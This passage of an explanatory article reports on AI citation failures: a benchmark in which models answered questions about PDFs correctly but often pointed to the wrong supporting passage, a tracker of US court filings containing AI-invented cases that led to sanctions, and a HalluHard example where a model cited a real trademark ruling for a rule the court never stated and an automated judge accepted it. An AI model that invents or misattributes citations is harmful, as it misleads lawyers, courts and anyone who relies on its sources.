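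Having the right document doesn't guarantee a correct citation either. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which averaged about 40 pages. Each model had to answer and point to the exact paragraph, table or figure that supported its answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone, but only 59 when the citation also had to be right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on the combined measure. Unlike the model in HalluHard's SimpleQA example, which cited the right source for a false claim, these models often gave a correct answer but pointed to the wrong evidence, perhaps because they had learned the answer in training or found it elsewhere in the document.

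### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have submitted invented cases and quotations to courts. Voss reports that a public tracker of US cases in which AI had made up citations listed about 200 in June 2025 and 1,598 by June 2026. In one of them, a court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

The total is only a rough guide, because Voss doesn't name the tracker and the same article describes Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate misleadingly. The eightfold increase also doesn't mean that models became less reliable, since more lawyers may have started using them and more judges and opponents may have started checking. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and how many of those contained no invented citations.

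The count probably also misses many instances in which a lawyer cites a real decision for a point the court never made. An opponent can discover a nonexistent case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the argument. One HalluHard answer cited a real trademark decision about the name "Fish-Fri" as authority for a general rule on puns in brand names. The automated judge accepted the claim because the court had discussed the name's phonetic spelling. A human checker compared the claim with the decision and found that the court had never stated the rule.
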